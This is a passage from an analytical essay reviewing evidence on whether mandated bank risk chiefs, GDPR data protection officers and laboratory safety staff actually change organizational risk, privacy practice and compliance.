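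The comparison banks were changing too. Treasury & Risk's *Bank Risk Officers Earn Big Bucks* (2011) describes how Citigroup, UBS and other companies raised the profile of their risk executives after the crisis. If the 19 comparison banks gave their existing risk officers more power while the four treated banks appointed their first ones, risk chiefs may have made both groups safer, and the comparison would show no effect.

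Regression discontinuity might have avoided some of these problems by comparing banks just above $50 billion in assets with banks just below. But only three banks near that threshold met the study's criteria, two below and one above, so the researchers could not run the test for officers. They did run it for risk committees, using banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets, and found no significant difference at the $10 billion threshold. The evidence that mandatory committees had little effect is therefore much better than the evidence about mandatory officers, although the paper draws the same conclusion about both.

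Banks did write more about risk. The average number of times the word "risk" appeared in their filings rose from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015. At the banks that had to appoint a risk chief, it rose from 107 before the law to 338 afterwards, but it rose by a similar amount at banks that already had one. Decoupling theory predicts such an increase, but here it occurred whether or not the law had forced a bank to create the post.

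### What the journal version changed

The study appeared in a journal five years later as *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024). It again found no evidence that either the committee or the officer affected bank risk. A summary of an intermediate draft, Drexel LeBow's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), had still reported weak evidence that the officer increased risk.

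In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, the researchers describe extending the data to 2018 and adding a fifth measure of risk, the share of loans on which borrowers had stopped paying. Of 120 versions of the analysis, 3% showed a significant reduction in risk, 14% a significant increase and 83% no significant effect.

Chance alone would produce a significant increase in about 2.5% of versions at the usual 5% level, so 14% is more than one would expect if the 120 versions were independent. They are not independent, because they reuse the same few banks. A peculiarity of one treated bank could appear in many versions, so the number of versions does not make up for the shortage of banks. The versions also mix results for committees with results for officers. Even with three more years of data, the researchers still could not run the discontinuity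 test for officers.

### Banks with powerful risk chiefs

Other research has looked at how much power a risk chief has. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, the manuscript of an article published the following year, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) start from the incentives of traders and executives, whose bonuses reward profits now, while the losses from a rare disaster come later and fall partly on others. Someone inside the bank therefore needs the power to restrain them. The rival hypothesis is that banks appoint risk managers to satisfy their supervisors but give them no real power.

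To measure power, the two economists built an index from banks' public filings. An earlier version, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, lists these components:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether the officer was among its five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the directors on the board committee that oversaw risk had banking experience
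- how often that committee met

The published index combines six measures of this kind using principal component analysis, which gives the most weight to those that tend to rise and fall together. A bank scores highly if it has a well-paid risk chief and attentive directors, so the index measures the officer and the board together.

The 72 listed banks in the sample held 78% of the assets of the American banking system in 2007. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to assets and better share returns during 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was also associated with lower tail risk the next year, even when the economists compared each bank with itself over time.

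In the 2010 version, which covers 74 banks from 2000 to 2008 and uses a slightly different measure of tail risk, a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk. If tail risk followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a bank from the middle of the sample to being safer than about 73% of the banks.

Selection could bias this estimate in either direction. Banks that traded more derivatives and rewarded their chief executive for risk tended to have a higher index, which suggests that some banks strengthened their controls because they needed them. This would cause the estimate to understate a risk chief's benefit. But some banks may be cautious in everything, which would cause it to overstate the benefit.

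Ellul and Yerramilli tested whether banks with high tail risk in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis, learned from the crisis and strengthened their controls more than other banks. These banks had lower index scores than the others over the next 11 years, and their scores did not rise faster. This fits the idea that aggressive banks have both high risks and weak controls.

Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of any such permanent culture, but after a bad year a board might both sell risky investments and promote the risk chief. The economists tried to account for this by using the average change in the index at similar banks as an instrument, and by using a method that draws on each bank's own history. The association remained. They accept that both explanations probably matter in practice and are very hard to separate.

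Pay is also an imperfect measure of an officer's power to say no. Treasury & Risk reports that Bank of America's risk chief, Bruce Thompson, earned $11.4 million in 2010, more than any other executive there, and became finance chief the next year. His pay and promotion show high standing, but an officer who hopes for such a promotion may not want to be known for blocking profitable deals. Still, Ellul and Yerramilli cite a mortgage study that supports the link between pay and caution. Benjamin Keys and colleagues found fewer defaults on loans from companies whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay.

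Reporting lines may matter too. According to Balasubramanyan and colleagues, a 2012 article by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose risk chief reported to the board of directors had higher share returns during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference.

However, share returns measure how well owners did, not how much danger a bank posed to its depositors or to other banks. Directors who wanted to hear from the risk chief directly may also have been more careful in other ways. The result comes from one crisis, so it can't show whether the same reporting line would help against a different kind of loss, such as fraud or a sudden withdrawal of deposits.

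### More of the riskiest derivatives

Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin reached a much less favorable conclusion in 2017. They studied derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or whether a company repays its debts. Banks can use derivatives to protect against losses or to bet on gains.

The sample covered the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a risk chief were substantially more likely to use credit derivatives and privately negotiated options and swaps, the riskiest kinds of derivatives. They were not more likely to use futures and forwards, which banks had traded for much longer. This makes it less likely that banks with risk chiefs were simply growing and using more derivatives of every kind.

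The university also gives the example of JPMorgan, whose credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a risk chief, and 2008. (The dollar amounts in the article appear to be about a thousand times too small, but this does not affect the ratio.) But the worldwide market for credit default swaps, the main type of credit derivative, grew roughly eighteenfold, from about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2002 to $39 trillion at the end of 2008, according to surveys by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the industry's trade body. Most of JPMorgan's growth could therefore have happened under any risk chief or none. The comparison across 157 banks is stronger evidence than this one case.

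Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suggest two ways in which risk chiefs might have increased the use of derivatives. The first is that the chiefs aimed to maximize risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit relative to the estimated risk of loss, rather than to keep losses small.

An honest officer with this goal could make a bank more dangerous, as an invented example shows. A bank's board limits its estimated loss to $600 million. Each of its loans earns $6 million a year and could lose $60 million, so it can hold 10 loans and earn $60 million. A new type of derivative earns $5 million and has an estimated loss of $25 million, so the bank can hold 24 of these and earn $120 million within the same limit. But the derivative is too new for the estimate to include a bad year, and each contract could actually lose $100 million. The bank could then lose $2.4 billion instead of $600 million, although the officer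 never broke the limit.

The history of the profession supports this explanation. Risk experts gained influence in the turbulent 1980s, lost it in the boom of the 1990s, and then presented themselves as able to raise profits. Pernell, quoted by the American Sociological Association, says they came to see a bank's financial cushion as a margin for error that "didn't serve shareholders". In the abstract of a talk, *Be Careful What You Regulate* (UC Irvine, 2015), Dobbin argues that other compliance professionals tend to exaggerate the danger of punishment to expand their own role, whereas risk chiefs pointed to the law to win their posts and then took their banks to the edge of acceptable risk.

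The second suggestion is moral licensing, in which managers on the trading desks police themselves less because the bank now seems responsible. The evidence is weaker here, since records of a bank's derivatives don't show why a trader bought them, and Pernell says only that appointing a risk chief may have led other managers to let down their guard.

Her account also fits delegation, since she suggests that managers thought someone else was handling risk. Researchers could distinguish delegation from licensing by studying a risk that the new officer clearly does not cover, such as brokers mistreating customers. Managers should become more careless about that risk too if licensing explains their behavior, but they would have no reason to if they were only delegating.

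The officers' goals explain the pattern of derivatives somewhat better than general carelessness does. An expert in risk models has a particular reason to favor new contracts that look cheap in those models. Careless traders might have bought more futures and forwards too, although these older contracts may have offered less room for large bets.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured derivatives partly to check this research, and found no significant increase at the banks that had to appoint an officer. The check is weak because it again depends on four banks. It also combines contracts on interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities without separating the riskiest types from the older ones, even though the earlier research mainly found a difference between types.

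### Which came first, the officer or the derivatives?

A bank that plans to trade credit derivatives needs someone who can estimate the possible losses. It may therefore appoint a risk chief before it begins trading, like the refiner that appoints a sustainability chief before it expands. The plan would then be the cause of both the appointment and the trading.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more derivatives trading had stronger risk management, which makes this explanation plausible. Because their index covers more than whether a bank had appointed a risk chief, the finding does not prove that derivatives trading led banks to create the post. But it suggests that a simple comparison of banks with and without risk chiefs would partly reflect which banks needed one.

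Dobbin answers that many banks appointed risk chiefs because of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. If so, those banks did not make the appointments because they planned to trade derivatives. But the law applied to public companies generally and did not require any of them to have a risk chief. Banks still chose whether to appoint one, and those with the most to gain from derivatives may have done so soonest.

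Canada's experience is a reason to doubt that risk chiefs alone led banks into derivatives. Many Canadian banks also appointed risk chiefs before the crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell told the University of Toronto that this was a puzzle, and wondered whether Canadian risk chiefs had different goals or whether chief executives and large investors restrained them. In either case, the effect of the post would depend on the officer's goals and oversight.

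### Presence and power

The new officers studied by Balasubramanyan and colleagues may have changed little because their banks already had someone doing the job. Ellul and Yerramilli counted a chief credit or compliance officer with bank-wide responsibility as a risk chief, and by that definition every bank in their sample had one by 2008. The four banks that later had to appoint an officer were large, so most of them were probably in that sample. For them, complying with the rule may have meant little more than giving an existing executive a new title.

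Even a genuinely new post can have no detectable average effect if few officers have power. Suppose a powerful risk chief reduces a bank's worst losses by 20%, while a weak one doesn't reduce them at all. If a rule makes ten banks create the post and only one gives its officer power, the average reduction is 2%. A study of ten banks could not detect that, but one that measured officers' power might find the bank where the officer made a difference.

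According to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*, JPMorgan had both a risk chief and a board risk committee in 2012, when traders in its London office lost $6 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had no risk chief for much of 2022, according to Banking Dive, although its $212 billion in assets put it far above the original threshold. It collapsed the next year. These cases show that having a risk chief does not always prevent large losses and that a bank can leave the post empty, but they don't show what a powerful officer would have done.

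The table compares the studies by whether banks had a choice.

| Study | Difference between banks | Did banks choose it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Having to appoint a risk chief | No | No clear effect on risk |
| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | Having a risk chief | Yes, under regulatory pressure | More of the riskiest derivatives |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Strength of the risk chief and board committee | Yes | Lower tail risk |
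| Aebi, Sabato and Schmid | Risk chief reporting to the board | Yes | Higher share returns in the crisis |

In this table, giving a risk chief power looks more useful than just having one, but the studies tested only power that banks had chosen to grant. A chief executive who gives a risk chief high pay and access to directors may already want to avoid large losses. In that case, a law that made a reckless bank pay its risk chief more would not make it safer. The Dodd-Frank rule did require a strong reporting line, but the researchers could not observe who the officers reported to, so they could not test whether it helped.

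Power can also make matters worse if the officer has the wrong goal. Pernell argues that banks gave risk experts much more power by making them executives, and that the experts used that power to promote derivatives. By contrast, Ellul and Yerramilli found in the 2010 version of their study that banks with a high index in 2006 traded fewer derivatives during the crisis. This may be because the index also measured the board's experience and activity, and an ambitious risk chief may behave differently when experienced directors meet often to question the results.

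Research on board risk committees suggests that a bank's reasons for setting one up matter. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* reports no reduction in risk at banks that set up a committee because Dodd-Frank required it. Banks that had done so voluntarily had lower tail risk but more volatile share prices. They did better when their committees had more expertise in risk. In interviews, committee chairs described active monitoring rather than rubber-stamping, though they had reason to describe their own work favorably. The voluntary committees may explain these banks' better results, but banks that recruited risk experts to their boards before any law required it were probably more careful to begin with.

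## Privacy officers: interviews, surveys and the European mandate

European law protects privacy officers more than the Dodd-Frank rule protected bank risk chiefs. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required public bodies and many companies to appoint a data protection officer. The officer reports to top management, and the employer may not dismiss the officer for doing the job.

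Good causal evidence that this requirement has improved privacy is hard to find. Most research on privacy officers consists of interviews, and two of the best-known projects report very different findings. One describes influential officers who had made privacy part of their companies' decisions, while the other describes engineers who designed products with little thought for privacy.

### What leading privacy officers said

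In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith reported that senior executives at the seven American companies he studied left privacy to middle managers, who had little expertise and reacted to problems as they arose. Congress passed no general privacy law in the following years, but companies hired privacy officers anyway. Bamberger and Mulligan (2013), in *Privacy in Europe*, tried to find out why.

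The two Berkeley scholars carried out more than 60 interviews in North America and Europe between 2008 and 2012. They asked academics, lawyers, regulators, campaigners and journalists to name the leading privacy officers, and then interviewed those officers, most of whom worked at large companies. They also read organizational charts and training materials. They cautioned that they could not use this method to describe companies in general. Intel and Nokia helped fund the project.

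American officers said that uncertainty about the law gave them influence. The Federal Trade Commission can punish any "unfair or deceptive" practice but publishes no complete list of them. A company can follow a detailed rule with a checklist, but predicting what the commission will object to next takes someone who follows its cases and talks to its critics. The officers spent about half their time with people outside the company. One officer's bosses said only that they wanted a wonderful privacy program, and asked the officer to tell them what that meant.

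State breach notification laws helped too. By the time of the study, 45 states required companies to tell people when their private data had been exposed. Lapses that nobody outside the company would once have noticed became news, and officers could use them to get the board's attention.

The officers also wanted privacy staff inside the business units. One officer had 20 people who worked only on privacy, and directed 300 more across the company. An employee who works with a product team can object to a feature early in its design, which avoids the expensive redesign a lawyer would have to request after first seeing the product a week before launch.

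Before the GDPR, German law already required an independent data protection officer at any company where at least ten people processed personal data by computer. Even so, the German officers said they had become powerful only recently, after publicity about data scandals and new rules on disclosing breaches. One estimated that more than half of companies had no officer, because they risked only a fine of about €10,000, and only if something went badly wrong.

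The leading German officers had regular access to the board, and one personally gave every board member an hour of training. They also had allies in the works councils, which represent employees and have a legal say in how a company monitors its staff.

Spanish and French companies faced similar laws on paper but mostly treated privacy as a matter of legal formalities, such as registering databases with the regulator. There were exceptions, including a French officer who sent senior managers two or three formal warnings a year and said that the company fixed each problem within a month.

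Bamberger and Mulligan concluded that broad rules, active regulators and public scrutiny lead companies to develop their own expertise, while detailed reporting rules encourage them to rely on the regulator's judgment. The comparison covers only four countries, which differ in many other ways. Officers also have an interest in saying that the law is too uncertain for anyone else to handle.

Their conclusion seems to conflict with Edelman's account of employment law, in which vague rules let employers satisfy judges with structures that change little in practice. The difference may be that deferential judges looked only at whether an employer had a policy, while the public learns from a breach notice that a company has failed to protect its data.

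Bamberger and Mulligan acknowledge that they did not measure how well any company protected privacy. Their interviews are evidence about internal process but do not show whether companies collected less data or handled it more carefully.

### What engineers said

In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) asked whether the officers' ideas had reached the people who build products. Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, he interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers, and based the article on those who had worked for high-technology companies. He also interviewed 14 lawyers at private firms. He found some of the technologists through other interviewees and others at conferences, so they are not a representative sample either.

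The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed had talked about customers' trust and expectations. The engineers Waldman interviewed usually had a narrower idea of privacy. Some thought it meant telling users what would happen to their data, and others thought it meant encryption. But a company can encrypt a customer's location history and still have no good reason to collect it. Almost all the lawyers Waldman interviewed also saw privacy as giving users notice and a choice.

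Few engineers could remember a one-to-one meeting with a lawyer or privacy specialist about their work. Teams of engineers alone settled privacy questions as they came up. In *Digging deeper into privacy on the ground*, an article from the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, Waldman recalled engineers who agreed privacy was important but said their job was to write code.

Waldman also points to products that ignored users' expectations. Snapchat promised messages that disappeared, but until October 2013 it stored videos in an unprotected part of the recipient's phone, where they could be found and kept. The first release of Pokémon Go gained full access to the Google accounts of players who used them to sign in, which its developers called a mistake. These examples show that bad designs reached the public, but Waldman chose them for that reason, and he does not say whether either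 company had a privacy officer at the time.

His later book, *Industry Unbound*, draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and observation, and covers privacy staff as well as engineers. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the book reveals how companies limit the influence of well-meaning privacy employees.

An account on the blog TeachPrivacy, apparently written by Waldman, describes how this happened to privacy impact assessments, in which a team is supposed to work out how a new product could harm people's privacy. At two companies the assessment had shrunk to a small chart on engineers' desks. One company told its engineers to answer "no" to every question about risk. The privacy staff who wrote the chart said they had to make things easy for engineers who did not understand privacy.

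### How both accounts could be right

Bamberger and Mulligan list self-service tools for impact assessments among the practices of leading companies. An interview with the person who designed such a tool is a poor way to find out whether it works, because that depends on what happens when an engineer answers "yes" to one of its questions. A privacy officer could truthfully say that every new product goes through an assessment, even if the assessment takes an engineer a minute and never changes anything.

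Even a large privacy staff can go unnoticed by most employees. If the officer with 20 specialists and 300 part-time helpers worked at a company of 50,000 people, there would be one specialist or helper for every 156 employees, and many engineers would never meet one.

But Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove, a privacy law scholar, that they had interviewed engineers and others at the same companies as well as privacy officers. In their 2013 article, they describe these other interviewees as managers and engineers responsible for carrying out the policies. Such people would naturally know more about privacy than a programmer whom Waldman met at a conference.

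The choice of companies also affects what a study finds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 privacy officers have real influence. If experts nominate the 40 they most admire, all 40 may come from that 100, and a researcher who interviews them will find influence in every case. A researcher who talks to engineers at randomly chosen companies will find it at about one in ten.

This explains only part of the disagreement, because some of Waldman's interviewees had worked at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, large companies of the kind Bamberger and Mulligan studied. A better test would be to interview randomly chosen engineers at the companies with the most admired officers, or to check how often an assessment there had changed a product.

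Like Bamberger and Mulligan, Waldman found that outside pressure matters. Companies were better at considering privacy in design if a regulator had intervened strongly against them. He sees his research as showing that the officers' ideas have not yet spread through their companies, rather than as refuting Bamberger and Mulligan's work.

### What the European rules require

Article 37 of the GDPR requires a data protection officer at public bodies, except courts acting as courts, and at any organization whose core activities involve regular and systematic large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records. A hospital or an online advertising company therefore needs an officer, but a bakery with a mailing list does not. Countries can extend the requirement to other organizations, and Germany requires an officer at any company where at least 20 people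 constantly process personal data by computer.

Article 39 sets out the job, which is to advise the organization, monitor whether it follows the law and deal with the regulator. Article 38 tries to make this possible:

- The organization must involve the officer properly and in good time in all matters of data protection.
- It must provide the resources the officer needs.
- It may not tell the officer how to carry out these tasks, or dismiss or penalize the officer for performing them.
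- The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.
- Any other duties the officer has must not create a conflict of interest.

An organization that breaks these rules can face a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The officer has no authority to stop management from acting, because management remains responsible for obeying the law and may reject the officer's advice. One of Bamberger and Mulligan's German interviewees described the same division of responsibility under the earlier law.

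The rule on conflicts of interest makes it harder to give the officer more power. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the rule in a case involving X-FAB Dresden, a chip maker. Reed Smith's *CJEU rules on DPO conflicts of interest under the GDPR* reports that the company's data protection officer also chaired its works council. The company dismissed him as officer at the request of the state's data protection regulator, and he sued to keep the post.

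The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)* (2023) held that a conflict of interest can exist if an officer's other duties include deciding why and how the organization processes personal data. An officer who made those decisions would have to check her own work. According to Hunton's *CJEU Clarifies Rules on Conflict of Interest in Relation to DPO Role*, courts have to judge each case on its circumstances, including the organization's structure. Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled against the X-FAB officer, because a works council chair typically cannot also serve as data protection officer. The works councils that had helped German officers gain influence could therefore also be too close to them.

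Putting a privacy officer in charge of product design would clearly conflict with this rule. Giving the officer a veto over products might also conflict with it, but the Court did not rule on that. The European model makes officers independent partly by keeping them out of the decisions they check, whereas the American officers in the interviews gained influence by taking part in such decisions.

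### Does protection from dismissal help?

The GDPR protects officers only against dismissal for performing their tasks. An employer can still dismiss an officer for theft, or claim that it is cutting costs, and the officer may struggle to prove the real reason. German law makes dismissal harder by requiring just cause. Simmons & Simmons' *The CJEU Judgment on DPO's Dismissal & Conflicts of Interest* (2023) explains that the Court accepted such stricter national rules as long as they do not undermine the GDPR's aims. A country could not, for example, force a company to keep an officer who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.

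Job security should matter most when an officer has to tell executives something they do not want to hear. Some of the German interviewees valued it for this reason. But they also said that some companies hired an outside officer instead, because it is easier to cancel a contract than to dismiss a protected employee. The GDPR also allows outside officers.

The German experience also suggests that legal protection alone is not enough to give officers influence. Officers there had legal independence for years before they gained much influence, and they credited the change to publicity about privacy failures. The law may still have helped, since officers with secure jobs and a right to reach top management were ready to use that publicity.

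An employer can also keep an officer in place but make the job impossible. Zunic Law's *CEO as Data Protection Officer?* describes an Austrian company that named its managing director as its data protection officer, with no hours set aside, no separate budget and no direct reporting line to the supervisory board. In 2024 the Austrian regulator fined the company €5,000, which would do little to deter a large company.

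### What the officers told regulators

In 2023 regulators from 25 European countries and regions examined how organizations were applying these rules. Most of the officers they questioned felt they had the skills they needed, received training, had clear tasks and could act independently, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, called the results encouraging.

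The EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) also reports that some organizations had not appointed an officer even though the law required one. Some officers lacked resources or expert knowledge, had conflicting duties, or did not report to the highest level of management. The Board recommended more guidance, more training and more enforcement by national regulators.

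The majority view probably makes the situation look better than it is. An organization that has illegally failed to appoint an officer has nobody to answer questions meant for officers. Officers who answer are describing their employer to the authority that can fine it, and an officer who says she has no independence may also be admitting she has not done her job.

The French regulator, CNIL, later published a study of whether officers bring companies economic benefits. PPC Land's *CNIL study reveals economic benefits of data protection officers in companies* says that the study drew on a January 2024 survey of 3,625 officers and demonstrated "measurable economic benefits". But the survey measured officers' beliefs about the value of their own work.

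In CNIL's *What are the economic benefits of having a DPO for a company?*, 42% of officers reported one of these benefits, compared with 50% of those whose company regularly consulted them. Being consulted may make officers more useful, or satisfied officers may be more likely to report both consultation and benefits. CNIL also found that companies whose business depends on data feared the consequences of a penalty more than the fine itself, which fits what the German officers said about publicity.

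Britain kept the European rules after leaving the EU, but a government bill would have replaced the officer with a "senior responsible individual" from the organization's senior management. That person would have had more authority over colleagues but less independence from the decisions they had to check. The bill lapsed before the 2024 election, and the data law Parliament passed in 2025 left the officer in place.

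### How the German threshold could provide a test

A comparison of breaches, complaints or fines before and after 2018 cannot isolate the officer's effect. The GDPR raised fines, created new rights and required organizations to report many breaches to regulators on the same day that the duty to appoint an officer took effect. Organizations that must have an officer also handle more sensitive data than others, so they would have more complaints even without one.

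Researchers cannot use a regression discontinuity for most of the European rule either, because "large scale" sets no numerical threshold. They could use one in Germany, where the threshold is 20 people, by comparing companies just above it with companies just below.

Researchers could compare companies by posing as customers and asking each one for a copy of the data it holds on them, which the GDPR generally requires it to provide within a month. The researchers would score the responses themselves, so the officer would have no control over the scoring. Breach reports would be a poor measure because, as with security chiefs, a better officer may find and report more breaches.

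Many companies below the threshold would have an officer anyway, and some above it would break the law by not having one, so the researchers would have to adjust for both. Suppose that 70% of companies just above the threshold have an officer, compared with 40% just below. Suppose also that 62% of those above answer correctly, compared with 59% below. The rule has then given an officer to an additional 30% of companies and raised correct answers by 3 percentage points. If it works only through those appointments, each officer raises the chance of a correct answer by 3 ÷ 0.30, or 10 percentage points.

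Detecting a 3-point difference reliably would take at least 4,200 companies on each side. The researchers would also need to know how many people at each company process data, which public records do not show, and whether companies keep that number at 19 to avoid the duty.

A change in German law allows a second comparison. In November 2019 the threshold rose from 10 people to 20, so companies with 10 to 19 no longer had a national duty to appoint an officer. If officers help, those companies should have become worse at answering requests relative to companies with 20 to 29, which still needed one. The pandemic began a few months later, but it would distort the comparison only if it affected the two groups differently.

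Both designs would measure the effect of a part-time officer at a small company, so they could not show the effect of a privacy chief with hundreds of staff at a large one.

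## How officers gain or lose influence: observation inside organizations

Interviews with privacy officers and engineers produced conflicting accounts, partly because people were describing their own work. A researcher who spends months inside an organization can see whether anyone does what an officer asks. Such studies cover few organizations, so they can show how an officer gains influence but not how often this happens. The most detailed follow laboratory safety staff, who rank well below chief officers but, like them, have to advise people they cannot command.

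### What can go down the drain?

In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency spent five days inspecting an American research university and recorded more than 3,000 violations. The agency and the university both regarded all but one as minor. The agency's main complaint was that nobody could say who was responsible for what in more than 500 laboratories. The university, which researchers call Eastern, agreed to build a safety management system and hired coordinators to oversee the laboratories in each academic department.

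In *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey (2011) studied these coordinators with a team of ethnographers. Between 2001 and 2007, the team observed meetings and laboratories, interviewed staff, ran surveys and collected documents. They traced more than 30 questions about safety rules from when each was first asked until the university settled on an answer.

The coordinators had some laboratory experience but no advanced training in the hazards, and the university's safety specialists were unwilling to help them. For example, city rules required corridors to be free of obstruction. An inspector had recently emptied a building until its corridors were clear enough, so scientists wanted to know how many feet of clearance the rule required, but a specialist would say only that it depended on the corridor.

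The coordinators took longer to find out which liquids could go down a laboratory sink. They met every week to compare what they had heard from specialists, scientists, maintenance staff and one coordinator's spouse. Many scientists believed that tanks in the basement purified whatever they poured away. Some buildings had such tanks, but renovations had removed or disconnected others, and scientists who moved to a building without tanks kept pouring liquids down the sink as before.

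The coordinators pressed for a single rule, and a sticker above the sinks then listed 11 categories of substance that could go down the drain. Laboratories had to bottle everything else for collection. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory and that this one would create unnecessary waste to collect. The coordinators accepted the extra waste because they expected a simple rule to improve compliance overall.

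Huising and Silbey conclude that the coordinators governed the gap between rules and practice but did not close it. They kept practice close to the rules and knew about many of the exceptions. The agency returned in the seventh year, acknowledged that compliance was still imperfect, and released Eastern from the agreement. Its decision is better evidence of the coordinators' effect than their own opinion, but Eastern's leaders had also spent heavily on safety, and the inspection could not separate the effect of that spending from the coordinators' effect. Eastern had no record of spills or toxic emissions even before 1999, so there was little room for outcomes to improve.

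The researchers think this approach requires outside inspectors who will return, unscheduled time, and bosses who don't supervise closely. A coordinator with a full calendar could not have spent days investigating the plumbing. But Eastern met all three conditions, so the study cannot show what would have happened without one of them. Some coordinators took no part in the group, and several of them left within months.

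### Two safety groups in the same laboratories

Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, compared two groups of specialists at Eastern. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw viruses, toxins and other biological materials. She shadowed both groups five days a week for four months, then returned several days a month for 22 months. She conducted 61 interviews and recorded 95 informal conversations. The comparison covers the 71 laboratories that both groups oversaw, so both dealt with the same researchers.

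The two groups had similar qualifications and formal powers. Both reviewed research plans before work began, and a laboratory needed an internal license to use either kind of material. They differed mainly in who did the routine work. The health physicists collected waste, delivered supplies and checked floors and sinks for contamination. The biosafety officers left most of these chores to contractors, maintenance staff and the laboratories.

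| | Health physicists | Biosafety officers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in the laboratories | Two or three times a month | Mainly annual inspections and training |
| Complaints from researchers | 7 | 13 |
| Complaints settled inside the laboratory | 7 | 2 |
| Result for the group | Kept control of its work | Lost control of several core tasks |

Health physicists and biosafety officers both required laboratories to keep their doors closed, and researchers hated the rule. One said that people in her laboratory would have to get up about 40 times a day. When a health physicist found a door open, he listened to the complaints, sympathized, repeated the rule and checked again over the next two days. The biosafety officers reprimanded laboratories at the annual inspection and did not know how unhappy people were. Department coordinators took the complaints to managers, learned that no law required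 closed doors, and got the biosafety rule changed.

The health physicists also did favors. They lent their basement laboratory to a professor during renovations, and he gave them information about the university's departments that they found invaluable. After 70 minutes of discussion at one meeting, the departments were left having to hire expensive outside help to move chemical and biological materials. A health physicist then offered to move the radioactive materials himself if the laboratories stopped using them two days beforehand. A faculty member thanked him afterwards and became more supportive of his work.

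Good relations might have led the health physicists to visit more often, rather than the visits leading to good relations. Huising traces the division of work to the preferences of the groups' founders, in 1949 and 1977, which makes this less likely. But the 20 complaints still allow a comparison of only two groups. Health physicists may also have had less trouble proving that someone had made a mistake, because radioactive contamination is usually easy to find with a Geiger counter.

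The study measures authority rather than safety. Before the new management system, the groups did not differ in recorded accidents or other failures. The health physicists' habit of settling problems privately could also hide danger. One of them found a contaminated needle in the wrong container, made the laboratory fix the mistake and arranged retraining within a week, but managers never heard about it. If every such incident stays private, managers cannot tell a laboratory with many misplaced needles from one with none.

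University laboratories are also unusually hard to govern. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, attribute this partly to professors' status and to how little outsiders understand scientific work. A company officer may need fewer favors if the chief executive is willing to overrule a plant manager.

### Tools that managers use without the expert

*How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) reports on a five-year field study of risk managers at two banks based in Britain. The study examined how these managers built personal connections with decision-makers, and how they adopted, used and reshaped tools, a practice the researchers call toolmaking.

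In a 2013 Harvard Business Review article, three researchers compared the risk groups at two banks they called Saxon and Anglo. In theory, the groups should have had the same influence, but Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's was little noticed outside its specialty. Saxon's risk managers had put their knowledge into tools that other managers used to make decisions.

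For example, a risk manager might design a one-page form that shows how much a set of mortgages would lose if house prices fell by 20%. If lending managers have to discuss that figure before they approve more loans, they will consider the danger even when no risk manager is in the room. They will also have questions about the figure and suggestions for improving the form, which gives the risk manager a reason to talk to them regularly.

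But people can use a tool without thinking, as engineers did when privacy assessments were reduced to a small chart on their desks. How often managers change or reject a loan because of the form is a better sign of influence than how many of them fill it in.

With only two banks, it is hard to separate the effect of toolmaking from other differences between them. For example, senior managers who already want to hear about risk are more likely to adopt a risk manager's tools. A risk chief's influence also does not necessarily make a bank more cautious, since banks with a risk chief held more of the riskiest derivatives.

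### When the work spreads and the post shrinks

An officer may lose influence by teaching colleagues to do the work. Risi and Wickert (2017), in *Reconsidering the ‘Symmetry’ Between Institutionalization and Professionalization*, studied corporate social responsibility managers, whose job is close to that of a sustainability chief, at multinational companies in Germany and Switzerland. They conducted 85 interviews with 58 people over 22 months and read company reports and organization charts, but did not observe the managers at work.

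Social responsibility managers were central at first, because few others knew what the work involved. They then taught purchasing, personnel and other departments to handle it themselves. "Our mission is fulfilled if we are no longer needed," one manager said. Once those departments had learned enough, they stopped inviting the managers to meetings, and some companies cut the managers' budgets and staff. At one utility, the team shrank from nine people to six while the company's social responsibility practices became more firmly established.

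A few managers kept their position by taking on new problems. At a retail and consumer products company, two members of one manager's team moved to marketing in 2014. He won two new posts, for hazardous chemicals in textiles and for data privacy, and kept his budget stable while the company cut costs elsewhere.

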